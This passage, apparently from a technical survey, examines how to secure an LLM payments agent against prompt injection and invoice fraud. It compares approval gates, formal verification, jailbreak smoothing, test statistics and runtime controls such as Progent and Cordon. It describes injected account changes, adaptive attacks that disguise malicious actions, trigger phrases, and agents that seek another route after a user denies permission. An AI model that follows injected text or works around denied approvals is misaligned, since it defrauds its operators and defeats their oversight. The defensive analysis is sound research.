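*PerMIT* makes the user the endorser from the start. The half of the agent that can call tools receives untrusted memory only as handles, which work like FIDES's variable names. If it calls the payment tool with a handle for the new account, a confirmation gate shows the user the exact account number, where it came from and the user's original instruction. If the user accepts, PerMIT creates a separate confirmed copy of the number, and the source stays untrusted.

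Its designers proved two theorems about this gate. Under action integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. Reasoning integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, typed input, random choices and schedule, but with any differences in the hidden text:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

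DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and B is what the agent did. Untrusted text can affect the agent only through what appears at the gate, so this is noninterference with one exception.

The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked both theorems for a single user and runs of any length, which is more than Louck's model covers. Both theorems assume correct source labels and a faithful display. Action integrity also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. If the manager accepts the fraudster's account, the payment is consistent with both theorems. The designers offer only paper proofs for part of the batch handling and for a shared memory that lets later users skip the gate once enough users have confirmed.

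The experiments give little evidence of how much the decisions at the gate help. Attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time, depending on the model, when the gate accepted every request, and none succeeded when models reviewed the requests in the user's place. The designers did not test attackers who adapt their text to those reviewers.

### What an approval covers

A *PerMIT* confirmation is reusable and does not tie a value to a task, a date or the other arguments of the call. Suppose the manager confirms 4,200 and the chair supplier's account for one payment, then 9,000 and the landlord's account for another. The rules would then allow the agent to pay 9,000 to the chair supplier. *PerMIT* acknowledges that an agent can combine separately approved values without a joint review, and accepts this so that users don't have to confirm the same value repeatedly.

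Louck's approvals are narrower. Each is a single-use token for one tool, value and amount, with a timestamp and a nonce (a number that is never reused). *Provable Authority* (2026), a white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues for their payments company, ChainIT, goes further. Their software computes a digest from the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and other fields. The digest is a short code that changes if any detail of the transaction changes. The approval applies to that digest, and the payment system accepts the approval once. The paper describes a product's design and is not evidence of how well the product works.

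| What happens after the approval | *PerMIT* | Louck | ChainIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent substitutes an account that nobody has approved | new confirmation | refused | refused |
| The agent substitutes an amount approved for another bill | allowed | refused | refused |
| The agent makes the same payment again | allowed | refused | refused |

Blackburn and colleagues want to prevent, among other things, a wire transfer to an account that changed after a manager approved the invoice. A digest would stop this because the changed payment would no longer match it. It would not help if the fraudster's account number was already in the invoice, because the manager would see and approve that number and the payment to it would match.

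The prompt may also leave out what the manager needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, "pay 4,200 to account 3310074482" can describe a payment completely and accurately without revealing that the account number was new yesterday. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

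A refusal can also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to finish the task when a user denies permission. If the manager rejects the new account at the payment tool, the agent might try to write it into the bank details instead, and the system has to treat that as the same request.

### Whether people check what they approve

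Approval works as an endorsement only if the person reviews the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed every action without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports had both problems. Users turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The counts come from reported problems, so they don't measure how often a careful or tired reviewer misses a bad request.

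Other evidence is less direct. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But the same document reports measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt their agents more often. Some users may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each request. That could suit a programmer who can undo a change, but the company may not get its money back after a transfer.

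*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred and is approving by reflex when the malicious request arrives. The comparison is an illustration, not a measurement, but it suggests sending the manager only the cases that software cannot settle, such as a new bank account.

The company could also test how well its reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. For the payments agent, the company could occasionally send the manager false changes of bank details, with the payments disabled, and count how many the manager approves.

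## Whether a learned policy can be certified as a transformation procedure

The manager would get far fewer approval requests if the company could certify the agent itself, as Clark and Wilson's rules let it certify the "record invoice" program. A language model certified this way could read an email and change the ledger directly, with no other program checking its figures. To be certified as a transformation procedure (TP), it would have to satisfy rules C2 and C5.

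### What the two rules demand

C2 requires a valid result from every valid starting state. C5 requires the procedure to turn every possible untrusted input into valid data or reject it. Let V be the set of valid states of the company's records, U the set of all possible inputs, and F(s, u) the state after the procedure has handled input u in state s. Together the rules require:

F(s, u) ∈ V for every s ∈ V and every u ∈ U

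Rejecting an invoice satisfies the condition because it leaves the records in state s, which is already valid. A procedure that rejected every invoice would satisfy it too, so the company also needs evidence that the procedure accepts good ones.

A reviewer can check the "record invoice" program against this condition because one line of code handles a huge number of inputs. If the program rejects any amount that differs from the order, the reviewer does not need to test 42,000 and 42,001 separately. A language model has no such line of code for its inputs, which are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and most invoices are longer.

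The company cannot test the model on every possible email, and choosing the tests cleverly does not avoid the problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a checker that sees only a model's answers, and never certifies a false claim, needs in the worst case about as many queries as there are possible inputs. A model could behave properly on every text except one, and the checker would find the exception only by trying that text. The paper concludes that verification is practical only when a compact rule describes the permitted inputs. The company could impose such a rule by accepting only an order number and an amount in fixed fields, but then an ordinary program could do the job. It wants a model because suppliers write their emails however they like.

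### Why inspection does not work

A certifier normally compares a program's text with the company's policy, but for a model neither exists in a suitable form. The weights are a long list of numbers, none of which is the rule for duplicate invoices. Developers train the model on examples of good behaviour without writing down what it should do with each email.

The weights are also only part of the program. What the agent does depends on the whole text in front of the model, and several parties write that text:

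| Part of the effective program | Who can change it | What a change does to a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the model's developer, with each new version | voids it |
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | the company's staff and the tools' suppliers | voids it |
| Saved memory | the agent | voids it, unless the certificate covers every possible note |
| The email being read | anyone | the certificate has to cover every possible email |

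Clark and Wilson barred anyone who creates a program from running it on production data. An agent that saves notes for later sessions changes its own program, since the notes affect how it acts, and then runs it. A fraudster's email changes the program in a similar way for the length of one task.

Recertifying a payment program after a one-line change was already a burden, but the reviewer could see which line had changed and reason about what it affected. A new model version changes the weights throughout, so the reviewer has no unchanged part to rely on, and the effects can be large. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded much less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, but a company that had certified Opus 4.8 could have learned this only by testing Opus 5.

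### Proving properties of a network

Someone who has the weights can do more than ask questions. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and a verification tool can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

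A tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5:

1. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂.
2. Adding the two limits gives an output of at most 2, which does not prove the claim.
3. The tool splits the problem. If a ≥ b, then h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If a < b, then h₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The claim is proved.

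Steps 1 and 2 are bound propagation. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describes this method as sound but incomplete, because it never certifies a false claim but may fail to certify a true one. Step 3 is branch and bound. Each unit that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so the tools avoid splitting where possible.

Researchers compare such tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are impressive results for the networks and properties in question, which included:

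| Benchmark | What a tool had to prove | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural safety certificates | a safety condition holds in every state of a control system with 2 to 6 variables | 1,000–4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | collision-avoidance advice to aircraft satisfies set properties over ranges of 5 inputs | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | the label of an image survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 68,000–76,000 |
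| VGG16 | the label of an image survives small changes to between one and all of 150,528 pixel values | 138 million |
| safeNLP | a sentence classifier gives the same label throughout a box of 30 numbers | 4,000 |

The 18 verification problems for VGG16, a large network, each concern whether small changes to one particular image alter its label. The properties that cover every possible state are for networks with only a handful of inputs. An emailed invoice presents both difficulties, because it has hundreds of tokens and the company needs a guarantee that covers every possible email, including those unlike any example.

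Even small networks take a lot of computation to verify. For one benchmark, researchers trained six image classifiers to be provable, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 2,994. One of the classifiers labelled 57.19% of ordinary test images correctly, since training for provability reduces accuracy. α,β-CROWN could prove that this classifier would still give the correct label after small changes to the image for only 35.49% of the test images.

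### How far the proofs reach into language models

Language models are transformers, which rely on attention. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token it has access to. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to how well their keys match the query. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that certifying a single head is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The worst case is quick to compute if the query is fixed, or if the attacker can choose only from a list of substitute words.

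Ataei tested a new method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and got bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of standard bound propagation. But the bounds apply to one head at a time and to limited changes in the tokens the head reads. In an agent, hundreds of tokens from a supplier's email pass through every head in every layer, and looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates through the layers of models of about GPT-2's size, but again only for a bounded neighbourhood of a given input.

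The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the company's problem. Its designers paraphrased a sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the results. The test is whether the tools can prove that a small classifier labels everything in the box the same way. The proof covers the classifier's 4,000 parameters but not the language model that produced the numbers. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box.

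A proof also applies to the network's mathematics, whereas a TP is the program that runs. Computers round numbers, and Ladner and colleagues warn that a result very close to a boundary can change with the details of how the network runs. Some researchers therefore verify the code itself. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools that do this solve only a single-digit percentage of whole-network problems, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the limit of what they can handle.

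Verification tools may become faster, and some of these limits will probably ease. The missing specification is a harder obstacle, because a prover needs a formal statement to prove. "The output never exceeds 1.5" is easy to state formally, but "the ledger entry matches what the supplier is asking for" would first need a mathematical definition of what a supplier is asking for in any email. If the company had that definition as a program, it could run the program on the email and would not need the model.

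### Certificates by majority vote

Randomised smoothing works without examining the network's internals. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original input cannot overturn it. Researchers first developed the method for images, and several groups have adapted it to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training.

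Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide most of the user's text in each copy and leave the standing instructions intact. The model then votes to refuse the request or comply with it. Suppose that the text has N tokens, each copy shows k of them at random, and an attacker has changed R. The chance that a copy shows none of the changed tokens is

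q = choose(N − R, k) / choose(N, k)

where choose(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from N. A copy without changed tokens gets the same vote as before, so the attacker can turn at most a share 1 − q of the votes. If a share p of the copies originally voted to refuse, refusal keeps its majority whenever

p − (1 − q) > 1/2

With 200 tokens, 20 of them visible in each copy, and 98% of the original votes going to refusal, this certifies the answer against any 6 changed tokens. With 7 changed tokens, q falls to 0.47 and the guarantee no longer holds.

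Cheng and colleagues give a weaker condition in their algorithm. With two possible answers it amounts to p − (1 − q) > 0, which ensures only that some copies still vote to refuse. For example, if each copy shows 100 of the 200 tokens and 60% of copies vote to refuse, the condition certifies the refusal against one changed token. But half of the copies contain that token, so an attacker who changed all their votes could leave as few as 10% voting to refuse. Their test results do not depend on this condition. On Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

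Other smoothing certificates rest on assumptions about attacks. SmoothLLM, an early method that changes characters at random, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks weaken gradually as more characters change. It instead uses a probability fitted to two known kinds of attack, which makes the certificate more believable but limits it to similar attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers an analysis that applies to any smoothing defence, including one used with a model whose weights are secret.

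None of these certificates would suit the invoice, even if the mathematics is correct, because they guarantee the same answer when a few tokens change, and the company needs a different answer when 4,200 becomes 5,000. A certificate against any one changed token would mean that the agent ignores the amount. The method also requires each copy to hide more than half of the text, since otherwise one changed token could change half the votes. Most copies will therefore not contain an amount that appears only once. Voting works better when the evidence is spread across the whole text, as it often is when the question is whether a request is harmful.

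The limit on changed tokens is also a problem. It makes sense when an attacker tampers with someone else's text, but a fraudster who sends an invoice writes all 200 tokens, so there is no original for the certificate to protect.

### What a clean test run shows

The company can always test the agent on invoices for which it knows the right result. Suppose that the agent gives a bad result with probability p on each invoice, and that the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the real ones. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the company excludes every p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate left is

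p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AgentDojo has 629 security cases, and some defences have passed them all. For n = 629, the formula gives about 0.48%, so a perfect score is compatible with up to 48 bad results in 10,000 invoices. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. A model that failed 0.48% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all 629 cases.

Tighter bounds need more cases, in almost exact proportion:

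| Bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them at 300 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 27 years |

The last row assumes no failures. With one failure, the company would need about 4.7 million cases to claim the same bound. Somebody also has to know the right result for every case, or a wrong entry that looks plausible will count as a success.

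Independent test cases are hard to obtain. AgentDojo's 629 cases come from only 97 user tasks. If a model's success depended only on the task, there would be 97 independent cases and the bound would rise to 3.0%. Repeated runs raise the same problem. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) ran seven business cases five times each, and its preferred method completed all 35 runs on six of seven models. For each of those six models, the failure rate would be bounded at 8.2% if all 35 runs were independent, but at 34.8% if only the seven cases were. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary on the same case, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle a new one.

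Every new model version, prompt or tool description restarts the count of test cases, because the earlier cases tested a different program. A company that needed 27 years of invoices would never finish before the next version. It can rerun saved invoices in much less time, which makes it practical to establish the weaker bounds after each change. But if its staff adjust the prompt until the saved invoices pass, those invoices no longer represent unseen ones, so the company has to keep collecting new ones.

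### When a fraudster chooses the input

All of these bounds describe an average over the source of the test cases. Let b(u) be the probability of a bad result on input u, and D(u) how often u occurs among ordinary invoices. Testing bounds

Σ D(u) · b(u)

while a fraudster looks for the input that makes b(u) largest. A low average puts no limit on that maximum.

Suppose the agent handles ordinary invoices perfectly but accepts a new bank account whenever an email cites "reconciliation memo 7Q", a phrase no honest supplier has ever written. The company could test the agent on three million genuine invoices without a failure, and its claim of less than one failure in a million on such invoices would be true. A fraudster who found the phrase would still succeed every time. If the company uses a publicly available model, the fraudster can search for such phrases on their own copy of the setup,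 without the company seeing the failed attempts.

Testing with attacks instead of ordinary invoices helps to find such weaknesses, but the bound then applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test set, and a fraudster may have a better source. Adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences that had passed their original tests. C5 covers "every possible value" because the people who choose the values may be looking for one that fails.

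The statistics remain useful where outsiders cannot influence the input. If the agent sorts records that the company's own staff produced, the test cases and the real cases come from the same source, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 holds until that source changes.

### Human clerks were never certified either

Optimists can reply that no clerk has ever met this standard. Nobody has checked a clerk's brain against a specification or tested a clerk on every possible email. Clerks misread figures and fall for forged letters, yet companies trust them with the books after an interview and some supervised work. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaces, rejecting it for lack of a proof would leave more errors in the books.

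The comparison between a learned policy and a human clerk is fair, but it supports using the policy as a clerk rather than certifying it as a transformation procedure (TP). Clark and Wilson never certified clerks as TPs. They treated whatever a clerk typed as unconstrained data and relied on certified programs and separation of duties to catch mistakes. A company that treated a learned policy the same way would keep certified programs between it and the ledger.

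A model's errors may also be less varied than those of a group of clerks. A forged letter that fools one clerk may not fool the next, and a clerk who pays a suspicious bill on Monday may learn of the mistake by Tuesday. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a phrase that fools the model once is likely to fool it on all 300 invoices that day, and at other companies that use it in a similar way. A model with the same average error rate as the clerks can therefore cause a much larger worst-case loss.

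The optimists' better argument is that assurance can come in grades, as it did in the Orange Book. The right grade for an agent depends on what a bad result costs and whether anyone can undo it. At the 0.48% bound, 10,000 emails could include 48 misfiled ones. Correcting them at 5 each would cost the company 240, whereas it would lose 201,600 if the agent instead sent 48 payments of 4,200 to the wrong place.

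| Task | What a bad result leads to | Is testing enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting supplier emails into folders | somebody looks in the wrong folder | yes |
| Drafting a reply that a clerk reads before sending | the clerk rewrites it | yes, if the clerk does read it |
| Suggesting an expense category, with a monthly review | a wrong heading until the review | yes |
| Reading an amount that the "record invoice" program checks against an order | the program rejects the invoice | yes, because the certified program is the TP |
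| Reading a consultant's bill that has no order behind it | the company pays the wrong sum | only for sums it can afford to lose |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | every later payment goes to the fraudster | no |

The top three rows hold even against an attacker. A fraudster who could get every email misfiled would cause a nuisance and gain little. In the last row, an attacker profits even if only one attempt in thousands succeeds, so the average failure rate hardly matters. The consultant's bill falls between these cases, and a company might reasonably set a limit per bill and per month and accept the remaining risk.

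### Certifying what the model writes

A model can also write a program to use as the transformation procedure instead of filling that role itself. C2 and C5 apply to the program regardless of who wrote it. Reviewers can read its code, which stays the same from one invoice to the next.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition, is an example of this. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, using mostly Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers, who include Bak, recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth.

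That record is good evidence, but it is not a certificate. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, which strongly discouraged false proofs. But on most problems nobody knew the answer beforehand, and a false proof was detected only if another tool found a valid counterexample. The organisers included two benchmarks designed to expose such errors, and they hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that an independent program can check.

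The company could have a model draft a program that checks invoices from a particular supplier, and a reviewer could compare the program's text with the order and payment rules before anyone used it. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, the model that wrote the program could not also run it on the real books. Releasing a better model would not void the certificate, because the program would run without the model. A person or a different model would still have to read the supplier's email and fill in the fields.

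## Whether limits on the agent's actions can replace certifying the model

If the company cannot certify its payments agent, it can still certify the software between the agent and the ledger. Everything the model writes then counts as a UDI, like text a clerk types, and a small conventional program determines which of the model's proposals take effect. This serves Clark and Wilson's goal of moving work from certification to enforcement. People certify the program, and the system applies it to every proposal, whether or not the model would have stayed within the limits without it.

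### An unverified controller with a simple fallback

Engineers who build aircraft and vehicles faced the same problem with controllers that were too complex to verify. One solution is the Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) credits to Sha and colleagues. A high-performance controller, which need not be verified, normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the first one is about to cause something unsafe. The simpler controller may perform worse, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes, because it is designed to guarantee safety.

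*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. The unverified controller can be a human pilot. If a collision is imminent, the system takes over and performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up. This manoeuvre cannot complete the pilot's mission, but according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback needs only to maintain or recover safety.

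For the payments agent, the fallback is to leave the bill unpaid and pass it to a clerk. That is much easier to certify than a flight manoeuvre, because doing nothing leaves the ledger valid. The harder part, in payments as in flight, is deciding when to switch, and a payment system has to check before the money leaves. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge. Its method computes every position a vehicle could soon reach and switches to the fallback if an obstacle lies among them.

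*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the fallback does not need to be verified in advance if the system checks safety while it runs. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The comparison is imperfect because a flight computer can predict a crash from positions and speeds that it measures, but whether a payment is wrong may depend on a phone call or a broken chair that no record mentions.

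### Tools that leave little to get wrong

The most direct way to limit the agent is to make each of its tools a certified transformation procedure (TP). How much this achieves depends on what the tool lets the model specify. Compare two payment tools:

```
pay(account, amount)
pay_invoice(invoice_number)
```

The first tool accepts any account and any amount, so its certifier has to decide which combinations are acceptable. The second tool takes the amount from the ledger and the account from the bank details. If the text the model supplies matches an unpaid invoice, the tool pays it. If the text matches no recorded invoice, or one the company has already paid, the tool refuses. These three cases cover every possible input, so a reviewer can check them all, as rule C5 requires.

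The second tool, `pay_invoice`, also limits the damage. The agent can never pay out more than the 16,200 the company has recorded as owing, and each payment goes to the account on file for a recorded creditor. If a rule only capped each payment at 5,000, the agent could move 1.5 million in a day by making 300 payments.

This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. *SecureClaw* therefore keeps the agent's own software away from every interface that acts on the outside world. The agent proposes an action, a policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program called the executor checks the approval again before acting. In a payment case study, the executor blocked all four unauthorised transfers and allowed the legitimate one. It also refused 25 scripted attempts to get round it, such as replaying an old approval, though the system's own designers wrote those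 tests. Their proof assumes that the approved request includes every detail that could change the action's effect.

Signing each step would be a weaker protection. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows which component produced an action, but not whether the component had authority to produce it or whether a changed destination was acceptable.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

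A company may have too many tools to redesign them all. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between the agent and its existing tools. The checker applies a policy, a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. For the invoice, one rule might allow `pay` only if the account is the one on file for the supplier and the amount is at most 5,000. The checker tests the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

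A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A hidden instruction in an email could influence those proposals, so an SMT solver (a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions) compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

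A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Lowering the payment limit from 5,000 to 4,200 passes this test. Raising it to 6,000 fails because it would allow a payment of 5,500. Replacing one permitted account with another also fails, because the new account was not allowed before. Changes that fail need approval, so the agent's options can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

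With GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent did not reduce the number of completed tasks by much. In these tests, however, the system automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee prevented nothing and the results mainly show how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o's first policy, without later changes, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so this review need not take much of the manager's time.

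The policy that limits the agent's actions still needs to be certified. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Clark and Wilson's rule C3 requires people to certify who may run what, but in Progent a language model drafts that list for each task. Progent partly addresses this with fixed general policies that take priority over the drafted ones. For example, a company could certify a general rule forbidding payments above 5,000, which the model's later policies could not override.

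### The June 2026 reproduction

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small trial of Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. The table gives averages over three runs. The adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the policy.

| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
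|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut successful attacks about sixfold, but the agent completed 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. In office work, the agent completed half as many tasks and security did not improve, because no attack had succeeded there even without Progent. The banking result is more encouraging for the company, because security improved and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

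The trial covered only the first eight user tasks in each group and left out travel, where the model got stuck in very long loops. The weak model may have written worse policies than GPT-4o would have, which could explain some of the lost tasks. The low figure for the adaptive attack may also reflect a poor attack, because disguising the instruction probably made it less forceful. Narisetty and colleagues did not try automated attacks that use the model's weights or attacks that use only permitted actions.

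### Cordon: holding effects until a check passes

A rule for each call can miss harm that arises from several calls together. Two payments of 4,200 to the same supplier each satisfy the rule, even if the company owes only one. *Cordon* therefore treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a shadow copy of local files, so a ledger kept there would not change yet. Outward actions, such as a bank transfer, wait in an outbox.
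2. **Validate.** Cordon examines the pending changes and actions together, along with the authority behind them and a record of which earlier results influenced them.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the transaction passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the transfer. Otherwise, it discards both.

Let T be the transaction, E its outward effects, and W and D its local writes and deletions. C_t stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time t. The commit rule is

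commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Because validation uses current constraints, a payment of 86,400 that the agent prepared under a limit of 100,000 would fail if the company had entered a new limit of 50,000 before the commit. Nine invariants define what a valid transaction must satisfy:

| Invariant | Requirement | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Nothing derived from a secret goes to an unauthorised outside destination. | Ledger totals stay out of replies to suppliers. |
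| I2 | Untrusted input cannot justify a sensitive local change unless the transaction passes validation. | An email cannot change the bank details by itself. |
| I3 | Outward effects wait until the commit. | No transfer leaves halfway through the task. |
| I4 | Aborting undoes every local change. | After a refused payment, the debt is still 16,200. |
| I5 | The transaction includes every operation with side effects, or Cordon records a violation. | A script cannot alter the ledger unnoticed. |
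| I6 | Authority stays within the task's purpose, resources, destination and time. | Permission to pay this bill does not cover the next. |
| I7 | The record of influences survives summaries and other transformations. | A reworded account number still traces back to the email. |
| I8 | An approval covers one object, action, destination and period. | The manager's approval applies only to this transfer. |
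| I9 | Decisions, approvals and recovery steps leave lasting records. | An auditor can find out who approved the transfer. |

I9 is close to Clark and Wilson's rule C4, and I5 has the same purpose as their rule E1. But none of the nine requires the books to balance, so the company would have to add that condition to its policy.

The transaction also has to survive a crash. What Cordon does when it restarts depends on how far the transaction had got:

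| State at the crash | What happens on restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of any execution | Cordon aborts the transaction. |
| Executing, with partial records | A person reviews it, because Cordon cannot tell how far the work got. |
| Validating | Cordon validates it again. |
| About to commit | Cordon finishes if the files still match a saved list of changes, and otherwise rolls back. |
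| Committed, aborted or rolled back | The outcome stands, though the outbox may still hold unfinished effects. |

If the machine crashes just after sending the 4,200, Cordon does not send it again unless it has evidence that the first transfer failed. A person may have to ask the bank whether it went through. Cordon can undo a change to a file it controls, but for a transfer it can only record what happened.

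Cordon's designers built 45 workflows that each ended in a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45, while their imitations of existing defences stopped 14 before the harm occurred and detected 5 afterwards. The workflows targeted the kinds of risk Cordon was built to control, so the results show that it works as intended but provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a person approved the risky workflows, the average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Cordon's guarantees do not cover plugins whose effects it cannot observe. *Kairos* (2026), a later system, judges each effect by trust labels, but people must specify in advance which sources are trusted.

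### Checking the result instead of the procedure

Clark and Wilson's integrity verification procedure (IVP) finds corruption that has already happened. With staged changes, a company can run a similar check on each result before accepting it. Let F(s, u) be the state the agent would leave the records in, starting from state s with input u. Let K be a checking program that compares the old state with the new one. The system then computes

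G(s, u) = F(s, u) if K accepts the change from s to F(s, u), and s otherwise

Suppose people have certified that K never accepts a change from a valid state to an invalid one. If s is valid, there are two possibilities:

1. K accepts the change, so the new state is valid.
2. K rejects the change, so the records stay in state s, which was already valid.

The records are valid either way. The argument requires no assumption about F, so it holds even if F is a language model reading a fraudster's email. The agent could make any edits to a copy of the ledger, and people would need to certify only K and the software that manages the copy for Clark and Wilson's induction to still work.

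For a payment, K should compare the records before and after. Cash and the debt to the supplier must fall by the same amount, no other balance may change, and the invoice must go from unpaid to paid. When the agent pays for the chairs, cash falls from 50,000 to 45,800 and total debts from 16,200 to 12,000. Testing only whether the books balance is not enough, because an agent that set every account to zero would pass. Assets would still equal debts plus equity.

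The 1987 workshop's assurance group objected that they expected an IVP to omit whatever the TP's designers had forgotten. This objection is stronger here because, if the agent replaces the certified TP, K is the only safeguard. For example, if K did not cover the separate list of unpaid invoices, nothing else would stop the agent from leaving the bill on that list.

K can compare the invoice with the warehouse's record of 60 chairs, but it cannot count the chairs. Checking results can therefore replace trust in the procedure only for internal consistency, meaning whether the records agree with each other.

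### The invoice under both kinds of limit

Suppose the agent has the broader tool, `pay(account, amount)`. A Progent rule allows payments only to the account on file and only up to 5,000. Cordon holds the transfer until K has also matched the payment to an unpaid invoice, an order and a delivery.

| What the agent proposes | Rule for the call | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 to the account on file | allows | accepts |
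| 4,200 to the account in the email | blocks | not reached |
| 42,000 to the account on file | blocks | not reached |
| 4,900 to the account on file | allows | rejects, since the invoice is for 4,200 |
| 4,200 a second time | allows | rejects, since the invoice is already paid |
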